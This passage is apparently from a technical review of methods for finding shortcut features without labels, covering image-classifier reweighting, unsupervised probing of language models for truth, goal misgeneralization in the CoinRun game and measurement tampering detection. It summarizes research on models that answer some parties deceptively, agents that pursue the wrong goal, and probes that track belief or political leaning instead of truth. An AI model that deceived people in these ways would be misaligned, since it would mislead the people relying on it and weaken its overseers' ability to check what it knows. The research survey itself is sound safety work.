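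(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

If 950 of 1,000 labeled photos fit a background shortcut and 50 break it, a model that follows the background 98% of the time misclassifies 49 of the 50 exceptions and 19 of the other photos. Exceptions make up 72% of the mistakes (49 of 68) but only 5% of the whole collection. If the second round of training counts each of the 68 misclassified photos 20 times, the exceptions make up about 43% of the total weight.

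The calculation assumes that the model has learned little besides the shortcut. A model that trains for longer memorizes the exceptions, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did with all 56 waterbirds on land, leaving no mistakes to collect. Researchers have to decide when to stop the first round and how much weight to add in the second, and they usually choose the settings that give the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with attribute annotations.

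### Spreading a few annotations

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, reasoned that anyone who has annotated a validation set for tuning might as well train on it too. Their method applies self-training to the shortcut instead of the class. A model learns to recognize backgrounds from the annotated photos and then annotates the rest:

1. Split the annotated photos in half, one half for training the background predictor and the other for checking it. Split the unannotated training photos into thirds.
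2. Train a predictor on the annotated half and on two of the thirds, using its own confident guesses as pseudo-labels. Let it annotate the remaining third. Repeat this with a new predictor for each third, so that no predictor annotates photos on which it has already reinforced its own guesses.
3. Combine each photo's class label with its guessed background to get a guessed group. Train a new classifier on these groups with group DRO, and tune it on the annotated photos.

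Step 2can underrepresent rare groups because a predictor becomes confident about common groups sooner. In CelebA, with blond hair as the class and gender as the spurious feature, blond men made up 0.83% of the unannotated photos but only 0.68% of those that passed a fixed confidence threshold. Nam and colleagues keep a threshold of 0.95 for the rarest group and raise the others until every group supplies about the same number of photos. This increased the share of blond men among the photos that passed to 29.5%.

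Adjusting the thresholds helped when annotations were scarce. With eight blond men in the annotated set, a predictor trained only on annotated photos correctly identified 68.7% of blond men as men. The figure was 67.8% with ordinary pseudo-labeling and 75.7% with the adjusted thresholds.

These are the final classifiers' worst-group accuracies. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments. The task is to identify the toxic ones, and the spurious feature is a mention of a demographic group.

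| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute, 5% of the annotations | 87.1% | 86.7% | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| Group DRO, every example annotated | 89.2% | 88.5% | 76.6% | 69.1% |

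The method in the fourth row used 993 annotated photos on CelebA, where full annotation would cover 182,637. On Waterbirds, it reached 88.9% with a tenth of the validation set and trained its predictor on only 58 photos. So few photos are probably enough because a feature that is easy enough to become a shortcut is also easy to learn from a few examples.

This approach requires extra computation (about nine hours on top of a 2.3-hour run for Waterbirds) and prior knowledge, because someone has to suspect that the model relies on the background before anyone can annotate it.

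### Clustering how a model behaves

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, replace that suspicion with a captioning model. It writes a short description of every training image, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives. For each class and each word, they compare the classifier's accuracy on images of that class with and without the word:

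score = tanh |ln (accuracy with the word / accuracy without it)|

If a classifier gets 98% of waterbirds right when the caption mentions water and 60% when it doesn't, "water" scores about 0.45. A word that makes no difference to accuracy scores zero. The ten highest-scoring words for landbirds in the Waterbirds dataset included "pool", "boat", "pond" and "beach", so the method also gives people a readable hint about the shortcut.

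Zheng and colleagues then represent each image as a list of the scores of the words in its caption, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the images into three clusters. The classifier seems to rely on similar features for images in the same cluster. They relabel each image with its combination of class and cluster, which turns two classes into six, and retrain the classifier to distinguish all six, sampling equally from the clusters within each class. They then recalculate the scores and repeat the process, since removing one shortcut can strengthen another. When used, the classifier outputs only the class.

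Worst-group accuracy reached 87.3% on Waterbirds and 81.2% on CelebA, compared with 66.4% and 45.7% for ordinary training. The method relies on outside information from the captioning model, which learned from people's descriptions of images. It could easily miss a shortcut that captions don't mention, such as a scanner's faint color cast. The scores are also useful only if the classifier makes some mistakes on the training images, because otherwise both accuracies are 100% and every score is zero.

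### Blurring the photos after training

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for exceptions among the training photos after the model has learned to classify them correctly. The idea is that the model handles ordinary photos with one broad rule but memorizes each exception separately, and that memorized answers change more easily when a photo is altered. Kumar blurs every training photo by a fixed amount, which removes fine detail but keeps the overall layout and colors, and flags the photos for which the model's answer changes. This requires running the trained model twice on each photo, but it doesn't require choosing when to stop training early.

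On Waterbirds, the blur changed the model's answer for about 70% of the photos in each rare group, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then splits each class into flagged and unflagged photos, which gives four sets. He retrains from the original starting weights, drawing a quarter of the training examples from each set. The counts below follow from the published rates.

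| Group | Photos | Flagged | Share of training before | Share after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 256 | 73.0% | 41.2% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 130 | 3.8% | 8.8% | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 39 | 1.2% | 13.2% | 57.3% | 80.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 37 | 22.0% | 36.8% | 93.6% | 93.5% |

The new share of waterbirds on land comes from both flagged and unflagged birds. The 76 flagged waterbirds (39 on land and 37 on water) supply a quarter of the draws, so the 39 on land supply 25% × 39/76, or 12.8%. The 1,037 unflagged waterbirds supply another quarter and include the 17 on land that the test missed, which add 25% × 17/1,037, or 0.4%.

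Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Retraining with true group labels, which gives every group exactly a quarter of the draws, reached 85.8%.

Kumar considers false alarms fairly harmless, because giving extra weight to an ordinary photo does little damage. But they may limit how much the real exceptions are upweighted. The flagged landbirds receive a quarter of the draws and include 256 false alarms and 130 real exceptions, so landbirds on water rise to only 8.8% of all draws. Accuracy on landbirds on water improved by just three points, to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% using true labels.

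Memorization is a plausible explanation, but there is a simpler one. Blurring removes much of a bird's detail but leaves the water or forest recognizable, so a model that uses both features will tend to switch to the class associated with the background. That would flag the same photos without any memorizing. It would also mean that blur suits this particular shortcut. If the shortcut were a small watermark, blurring could erase it and flag the ordinary photos instead. Kumar reports one training run on one dataset, with one blur size, and no comparison with other published methods under matched conditions.

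### Keeping the groups inside the classifier

Garg and colleagues build the guessed groups into the classifier, which they call a neural classification tree, whereas the methods above discard the groups after retraining. The network first trains for one to three passes through the data. Each class then splits into an "easy" branch for the examples the network got right and a "hard" branch for the ones it got wrong. Each branch gets its own head and serves as a new label for a longer round of training. The procedure can split again if this seems to help. The network predicts the class of the highest-scoring branch, and that branch also indicates whether the input resembles the ordinary examples or the exceptions.

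On Waterbirds, the tree placed 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land in the hard branches of their classes. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. ExMap, an earlier method that clusters heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction, had reached 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, so the tree's main advantage is that users can see the groups.

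The method helps little if the exceptions are easy to learn. In one digit dataset, the rare group was eights, because the experimenters had removed most of them from the training data. Ordinary training already scored 93.9% on the worst group, and the tree scored 93.7%.

### Who still needs annotated validation data

A common objection to methods that claim to need no annotations is that their developers tune them on annotated validation data. For some methods this is a serious problem. Zheng and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy with and without such data:

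| Method | Waterbirds, annotated tuning | Waterbirds, none | CelebA, annotated tuning | CelebA, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 80.2% | 77.4% | 69.4% | 46.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues' method | 88.1% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary training | – | 66.4% | – | 45.7% |

When tuned without group annotations, *Just Train Twice* did worse than ordinary training on both datasets, so most of its published benefit depended on knowing the groups in the validation set. It may not need many annotations, though. In Nam and colleagues' comparison, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 86.9% with a tenth of the annotations but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth.

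Spread Spurious Attribute uses annotated validation data for both training and tuning, while the three later methods use none. To choose between versions of their classifier, Zheng and colleagues calculate accuracy on the validation images that share each caption word, then average the results across words. Garg and colleagues use the lowest accuracy among the groups their tree has inferred. They compared this measure with true worst-group accuracy during training and found rank correlations of 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA, but only 0.43 on the dataset with few eights. Kumar's test has no stopping point to tune, but it still requires choosing a blur size.

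Even so, knowledge of the shortcut can enter in less visible ways. A model that classifies by background alone would get half of the balanced Waterbirds validation set wrong, so that set penalizes the shortcut even without annotations, whereas a validation set drawn from the makers' own collection would not. Zheng and colleagues also recommended three clusters for most cases after comparing different numbers by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which requires annotations.

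Small differences between these papers' results mean little, because their results for ordinary training differ by more than most of the methods do. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy for ordinary training ranges from 57.3% in Kumar's experiment to 72.6% in the figures that Nam and colleagues use.

### What held up with eight exceptions

Delzer and Bender tested the recipe under harder conditions in April 2026. They used five image collections: synthetic squares, faces with a watermark, faces with hair color as the class and gender as the shortcut, tissue images from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles whose size correlates with their maturity. Four of these came in two versions, making nine datasets. Except for the follicles, each dataset had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each rare group.

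To infer the groups, Delzer and Bender used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes a heatmap of what influenced each prediction and clusters similar heatmaps. It gave usable annotations on five of the nine datasets. The annotations were almost perfect for the squares, where the shortcut was background brightness, but only 20% were correct in one rare group of watermarked faces. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they marked the clusters by hand on plots. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have obtained the same results.

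The study then compared five ways to correct a biased classifier. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting retrain it with balanced or weighted groups. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, both forms of Class Artifact Compensation, find the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC retrains the network to be less sensitive to it. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits each image just enough to change the classifier's answer and shows the result to a teacher. If the teacher finds that the true class hasn't changed, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

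The table averages their results across datasets. For each dataset, the measure is the mean of the accuracies on the four groups.

| Method | Nine datasets, true annotations | Five datasets, true annotations | Five datasets, SpRAy annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
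| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (uses no annotations) | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Balancing and reweighting, which usually follow group inference, performed worst. On most datasets, deep feature reweighting had only 32 images to learn from, and the biased classifier had usually memorized them all, leaving almost no error to correct. Its developers recommend using separate images for this step, but Delzer and Bender ruled that out to keep the comparison fair. RR-ClArC did well on average but was inconsistent. On the follicles, it scored 79.8% with true annotations but 68.8% with SpRAy's, which was lower than the uncorrected classifier's score.

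CFKD was the best method on six of the nine datasets, but the comparison favors it. Its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, and the other methods had no such source of correct answers. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. CFKD failed to improve results on one version of the tissue dataset, and the researchers couldn't tell why because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the edited tissue images were realistic.

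### When no example breaks the correlation

All the methods that reweight or relabel need exceptions in the data. In Garg and colleagues' formula, the share of exceptions among the mistakes falls to zero when ρ is 1. With 1,000 photos that all fit the shortcut, the model in the earlier example would still make 20 mistakes, all on ordinary photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. Giving those photos more weight would not reduce the model's reliance on the background.

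The more elaborate methods fail for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues set a word's score to zero if it describes every image of a class or none, which excludes exactly the features completely correlated with the label. Even if Spread Spurious Attribute annotated every background correctly, there would be no cows on sand to put in the rare group. Blurring might flag some photos, but none would be exceptions to the correlation.

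Of the five correction methods that Delzer and Bender compared, only CFKD can work in this case, because it creates the missing images and obtains labels for them. Adding real, unlabeled photos of cows on sand would not make inferring groups and retraining work, because identifying the model's mistakes requires class labels. Disagreement training can use such photos because it searches for a second rule rather than for mistakes.

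## Experiments in which unlabeled data leads to the wrong feature

Every method so far starts from some labeled examples. Researchers have also tried to do without labels with language models, because a model may have information that people cannot check. A model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns to get high ratings from people may make errors the raters miss. If the model's activations still track which statements are true, a probe could detect this. But fitting a probe normally requires labels, and people cannot provide them for questions they cannot answer.

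### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed using logic instead of labels. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and they expected few other features in a language model to behave this way. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
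2. Run both statements through the language model and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the last word.
4. Fit a probe that converts the activations into a probability that the statement is true.

If the probe gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the loss for the pair is

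[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the lower probability toward zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. To answer a new question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is yes.

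The loss does not determine which side of the probe corresponds to true statements, because a perfect probe and its opposite both have a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues checked both versions against the correct answers and reported the better one. They also describe a way to choose between them without labels.

On ten datasets with equal numbers of each answer, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe fitted with labels gave 83.7%. In another test, each new question came after several incorrectly answered ones. This lowered the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weak evidence that CCS can recover correct answers when a model outputs false ones, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the prefix may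 simply have confused it.

A simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), did almost as well. PCA finds the direction in which data varies most, and it reached 70.1% when applied to the differences between paired activations. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is salient, meaning that it stands out in the activations. But the result could also mean that both methods return whatever stands out most, whether or not that is truth.

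### Many features fit the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe can reach zero loss by giving the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "No" statement 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. A second theorem covers imperfect probes, using a corrected version of the loss that treats probabilities near 0 and 1 alike. For any probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers and has the same corrected loss.

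The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features the methods find in practice. They added distracting text to the prompts and fitted each probe from 50 random starting points.

In the first experiment, the task was to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. With Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% for every unsupervised method. PCA and a standard clustering method sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

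The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then stated at random that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice rather than what Alice believed, though that would still be an unintended feature.

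In the third experiment, the task was to identify a text's topic, after several examples that Alice had answered. She answered correctly except when the text was about a company, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. The prompt never gave her opinion on the new text, but when that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would give. These probes did well on other topics and differed from the successful ones only in their random starting weights. PCA and clustering mostly remained accurate.

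Probes fitted with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the correct answers were available in the activations, but the unsupervised methods failed to select them.

Farquhar and colleagues also discuss a possible reply, made by Burns in a 2022 essay, that even if several features behave like truth, there may be few enough to list and check. They expect the list to be long, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk on the paper, Varma (2024) suggested looking for differences between how a network represents truth and how it represents other features.

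Researchers have since revised CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar pairs and subtracting each group's average, to remove differences such as "Banana" versus "Shed". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) finds that one of the two loss terms is necessary for a different reason than Burns and colleagues gave, and replaces the search with a linear calculation. It also confirms earlier evidence that models encode truth together with polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negative).

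### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried a stronger requirement than logical consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which a language model can predict each label from all the others. The score for a set of labels is

α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples) − number of contradictions,

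where P is the model's probability for label yᵢ on example xᵢ, and α sets how much predictability counts. ICM starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, resolves any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Sometimes it keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck.

Wen and colleagues trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with CCS and with models trained on external labels. The tasks were checking solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), recognizing common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and picking the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca).

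| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The outside labels are correct answers for the first two tasks and single human judgments for Alpaca.

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues, because it favors labels that express one coherent concept. But Alice's opinion is also a coherent concept, so this requirement may not exclude it. Wen and colleagues also tested a related limit. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used ICM to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, since that preference can't be inferred from the poems or the model. The same is true of the two teams who want to sort the same cow and camel photos differently, because the sorting each team wants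 can't be inferred from the photos or the model.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that such methods work if the pretrained model's expectations already approximate the process that produced the data well. In that case, the outside information comes from pretraining.

The benchmarks may also have been too easy. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, showed models a few examples with random labels before each question. This closed 53% to 93% of the accuracy gap between showing no examples and showing many correctly labeled ones. Using the model's own answers as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100%. Increasing the number of training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 raised accuracy by about another 10 points with correct labels, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing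 or collapsed.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labeled 256 examples. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own. On TruthfulQA, ICM's consistency rule uses the correct answers, because it requires two responses to the same question to get the same label if both are true or both are false. If a model recognizes one false response, the rule can determine the labels of the others, so the 90.9% in the table may be too high.

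### When the prompt asks for one feature and the method finds another

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on harder data, using Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained. Besides CCS and PCA, they tested ordinary prompting and "bootstrapped" prompting, which feeds a model's answers back as examples. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, in which a probe is trained on labeled easy questions and then used to answer hard ones. The easy questions were statements about which of two numbers is larger.

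They first asked the smaller model, with 8 billion weights, to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a math problem, after adding a distracting feature to one of the two at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the answers, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when one solution had extra punctuation, and within 2 points when one had a change of tense.

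The next experiments used features that were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. Canavan and colleagues ran every method twice, once with a prompt asking whether the statement was left-wing and once with a prompt asking whether it was factually correct.

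| Dataset | Feature in the prompt | Feature that the answers matched better | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | Political leaning | Political leaning | None |
| LIAR | Factual correctness | Political leaning | PCA ensembles |
| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity, or both about equally | Bootstrapped prompting |

On Civil Comments, the dataset of online comments, the methods did well when the prompt asked about toxicity.

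Most methods found political leaning instead of correctness, even though the prompt named correctness as the intended feature, which is more guidance than the cow and camel classifier receives. A lack of conflicting examples doesn't explain these failures, because the two features are unrelated in LIAR, so many statements are true and right-wing or false and left-wing.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning and toxicity are more salient to the model, but they infer this from their results and did not measure salience separately, so it remains a hypothesis for these two datasets. Farquhar and colleagues provide more direct evidence with plots of the activations. Prompts ending in "Banana" and "Shed" form the most distinct groups, and the difference between positive and negative reviews is visible but smaller.

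### Rare cases and questions without an answer

The CCS experiments used equal numbers of each answer, but someone looking for malicious computer code will have mostly harmless examples. In theory, this imbalance should be a serious problem for CCS. If every claim in the training data is correct, every "Yes" statement is true and every "No" statement is false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words.

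On math solutions, CCS and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct solutions, as predicted. When trained only on incorrect ones, they did as well as on balanced data or better, which Canavan and colleagues had not expected.

The second test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmful program. Canavan and colleagues used AUC to measure how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe fitted to number comparisons scored above 0.75. That probe, which doesn't use the training sequences, reached 0.87 with the larger model (70 billion weights). With the smaller model, it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 on balanced data.

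Scores were low even on balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute in an online summary to salient features such as answer length. A method could also use style as a shortcut to separate some of the dataset's safe sequences from the malicious ones, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

The last test mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the math solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total variance in scores that came from variation among the math scores:

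relative confidence = ½ Var(math scores) / Var(all scores),

with both kinds of example weighted equally. The result is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. It is 80% if they have the same average but the math scores have twice the standard deviation.

Some methods had an AUC above 0.8 on the math solutions, but no method without access to the correct labels reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS had largely learned to separate math from politics, and bootstrapped prompting classified every politically liberal answer as correct. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of math and politics is unrealistic and that the obvious difference between the two misled some methods. A user who saw only the confident scores could still mistake a political preference for a fact.

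### Ensembles and easy labels

If the most salient feature is the wrong one, the right one may still be among the next few. Canavan and colleagues examined two ways to use this. The first combines many predictors in an ensemble, in the hope that some of them correlate with the truth. They took up to 256 PCA directions or random probes and added them one at a time, reversing the predictions of any that disagreed with the current ensemble on more than half the examples. Unlike classifiers trained to disagree, these predictors are combined into a single vote.

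The other idea is to combine unlabeled hard questions with labeled easy ones. The hard questions reveal which features are salient, and the easy labels help exclude those unrelated to truth. One version fits a probe by minimizing the sum of the CCS loss on hard questions and an ordinary loss on easy ones. Another uses both ideas, weighting each predictor in an ensemble by its AUC on the easy questions.

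Both ideas helped sometimes. Ensembles of PCA directions were the only methods that followed factual correctness more than political leaning on LIAR, but they did not solve the problem on Civil Comments. Adding unlabeled hard data didn't help on the command sequences with few or no malicious examples, where no combined method matched the 0.87 that the larger model reached with easy labels alone. Canavan and colleagues tried cluster-norm on the math problems with a professor's answer and found no appreciable improvement.

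The weighting may be too mild to exclude a wrong feature. The formula gives a direction with an AUC of 0.9 on the easy questions about 55 times the weight of one that does no better than chance. But if the other 255 directions are all at chance, the better direction has only 18% of the total weight. Directions with large variation also count for more in the sum, and the political direction could well be one of them.

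Combining the predictors into one answer also prevents a user from examining them separately. On LIAR, a method that reported two ways of dividing the statements would have exposed the ambiguity. A fact-checker could have looked up a few statements on which the two differed and kept the right division. Unlabeled data can supply a list of candidate features, but a method that returns only the most salient one can return an unintended feature without any sign of a problem. Canavan and colleagues warn of such silent failures because people would use these methods where they have no labels to check the answers.

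### What easy labels leave open

Easy labels can rule out a candidate feature only if that feature gives wrong answers on the easy questions. A feature that tracks political leaning should score near chance on number comparisons, so the labels would exclude it. A feature that tracks what most people believe is harder to exclude, because people are usually right about easy questions. Belief and truth then agree on every labeled example and differ only on the hard questions, just as grass and cows appear together in the source photos.

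*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can fail badly in this situation even with correct labels. The models in the experiment answered allies truthfully and rivals deceptively. With allies, the true answer always matched the answer the model was supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those cases could not distinguish the two. On new cases with rivals, its AUC for truth was 0.006, meaning it ranked them almost exactly backwards. When the training data included labeled cases with rivals, the AUC was 1.000. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, but a shortage of data would not explain the first probe's nearly perfect reversal.

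The remedy there was to label cases in which the two features conflict, but nobody can directly supply those labels for questions beyond human ability. A commenter on Shrivastava and colleagues' post adds that training on easy questions works poorly when the hard questions are different enough. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, so that it can later answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This also depends on how the model extrapolates from cases that people or existing tools can judge.

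## Tests on a game agent, tampered measurements and preferences

Systems that act can also extrapolate wrongly. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that tries out actions, and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term goal misgeneralization for an agent that remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent can use its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

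### A coin that was always on the right

Their main example is CoinRun, a simple video game that OpenAI researchers introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the left end of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the right end, which is the only source of reward. "Get the coin" and "go right" are therefore completely correlated, since they earn the same reward on every level.

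Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still crossed the levels skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the far end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated this failure.

The failure is easy to fix if the agent can earn rewards in more varied levels. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In the 2022 replication, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead favors training levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best possible, which made agents more robust in simple grid worlds. All three remedies require rewards in levels where the two goals conflict.

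### Choosing a goal without new rewards

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to do without those rewards. Two of the five worked at Aligned AI, and the team used an early version of ACE. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Train an agent on levels with the coin at the far right.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and save the first 50 time steps of each. The agent gets no rewards here.
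3. Use ACE to compare these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded moments from the original levels. ACE produces two reward functions, which are rules for scoring a situation. One gives high scores for reaching the right end and the other for reaching the coin.
4. Show a person a high-scoring image for each reward function and ask which is correct.
5. Train the agent for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function's scores as rewards.

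They also tested a "prudent" agent that skips the fourth step and pursues the average of the two reward functions. These are the results on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves and jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

The first figure is high because the coin often lies on the way to the right end. Armstrong and colleagues describe the ACE agent's result as a more than fourfold improvement over ordinary training, but they are comparing margins over this baseline (16.2 points and 3.6 points). The ACE agent got the coin on about 13 more levels in every 100 than the ordinary agent did, but still missed it on 28. Armstrong and colleagues don't give a score for an agent trained with true rewards on these levels, so it is unclear how much better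 an agent could do. They also don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

Unlike the ordinary agent, the ACE agent had some practice on the new kind of level. This probably explains little of the gain, since the practice lasted 100,000 steps, or 0.05% of the 200 million in ordinary training. The agents' behavior is better evidence that the goal changed. On one level, both agents jumped over the coin. The ordinary agent then jumped against the right wall indefinitely, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin.

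The best score depended on a person choosing between two images. The choice provided only one bit of information, but the recordings did not contain it, just as the cow and camel photos could not show which team's rule was intended. The choice was easy because the images made the difference between the goals obvious.

In a Fortune article about the company, Kahn (2023) reports that ACE needed 50 examples to find the right goal, and that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many. The 50 examples don't include the further training in the fifth step. A level lasts at most 1,000 time steps, so that training involved at least 100 more attempts at levels with moved coins.

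Armstrong and colleagues disclosed the data, the training steps and the scores, but they called ACE "proprietary" and did not publish its loss function. In 2025, Daniels and colleagues, who include Armstrong and two of his CoinRun coauthors, published a version for classifiers. They note that a patent is pending and that Aligned AI partly funded the work. They did not repeat the CoinRun test, and no group independent of ACE's developers appears to have done so.

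### An agent that may not represent the coin

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tests a different remedy for the same failure. The agent could ask for help from a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Help raised the score, but an agent that asked when unsure of its next action usually asked at the right wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking when a detector found unusual activations worked better, but only about as well as asking at random moments.

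To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the new levels to decide when to request help. One received the game's images and requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's activations and requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% of the time without it, mostly near ledges.

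Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations do not seem to represent the coin. Their evidence is indirect, since they did not fit a probe for the coin. If they are right, a method that uses only those activations cannot find the intended goal, however many unlabeled levels it has. ACE's reward functions used the game's images, so they could detect a feature that the trained agent had ignored.

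### Real and fake positive readings

Measurement tampering detection is the task of telling real positive readings from fake ones. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces datasets in which each text comes with several yes-or-no checks on whether some outcome occurred. When every check comes back "yes", the example is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not.

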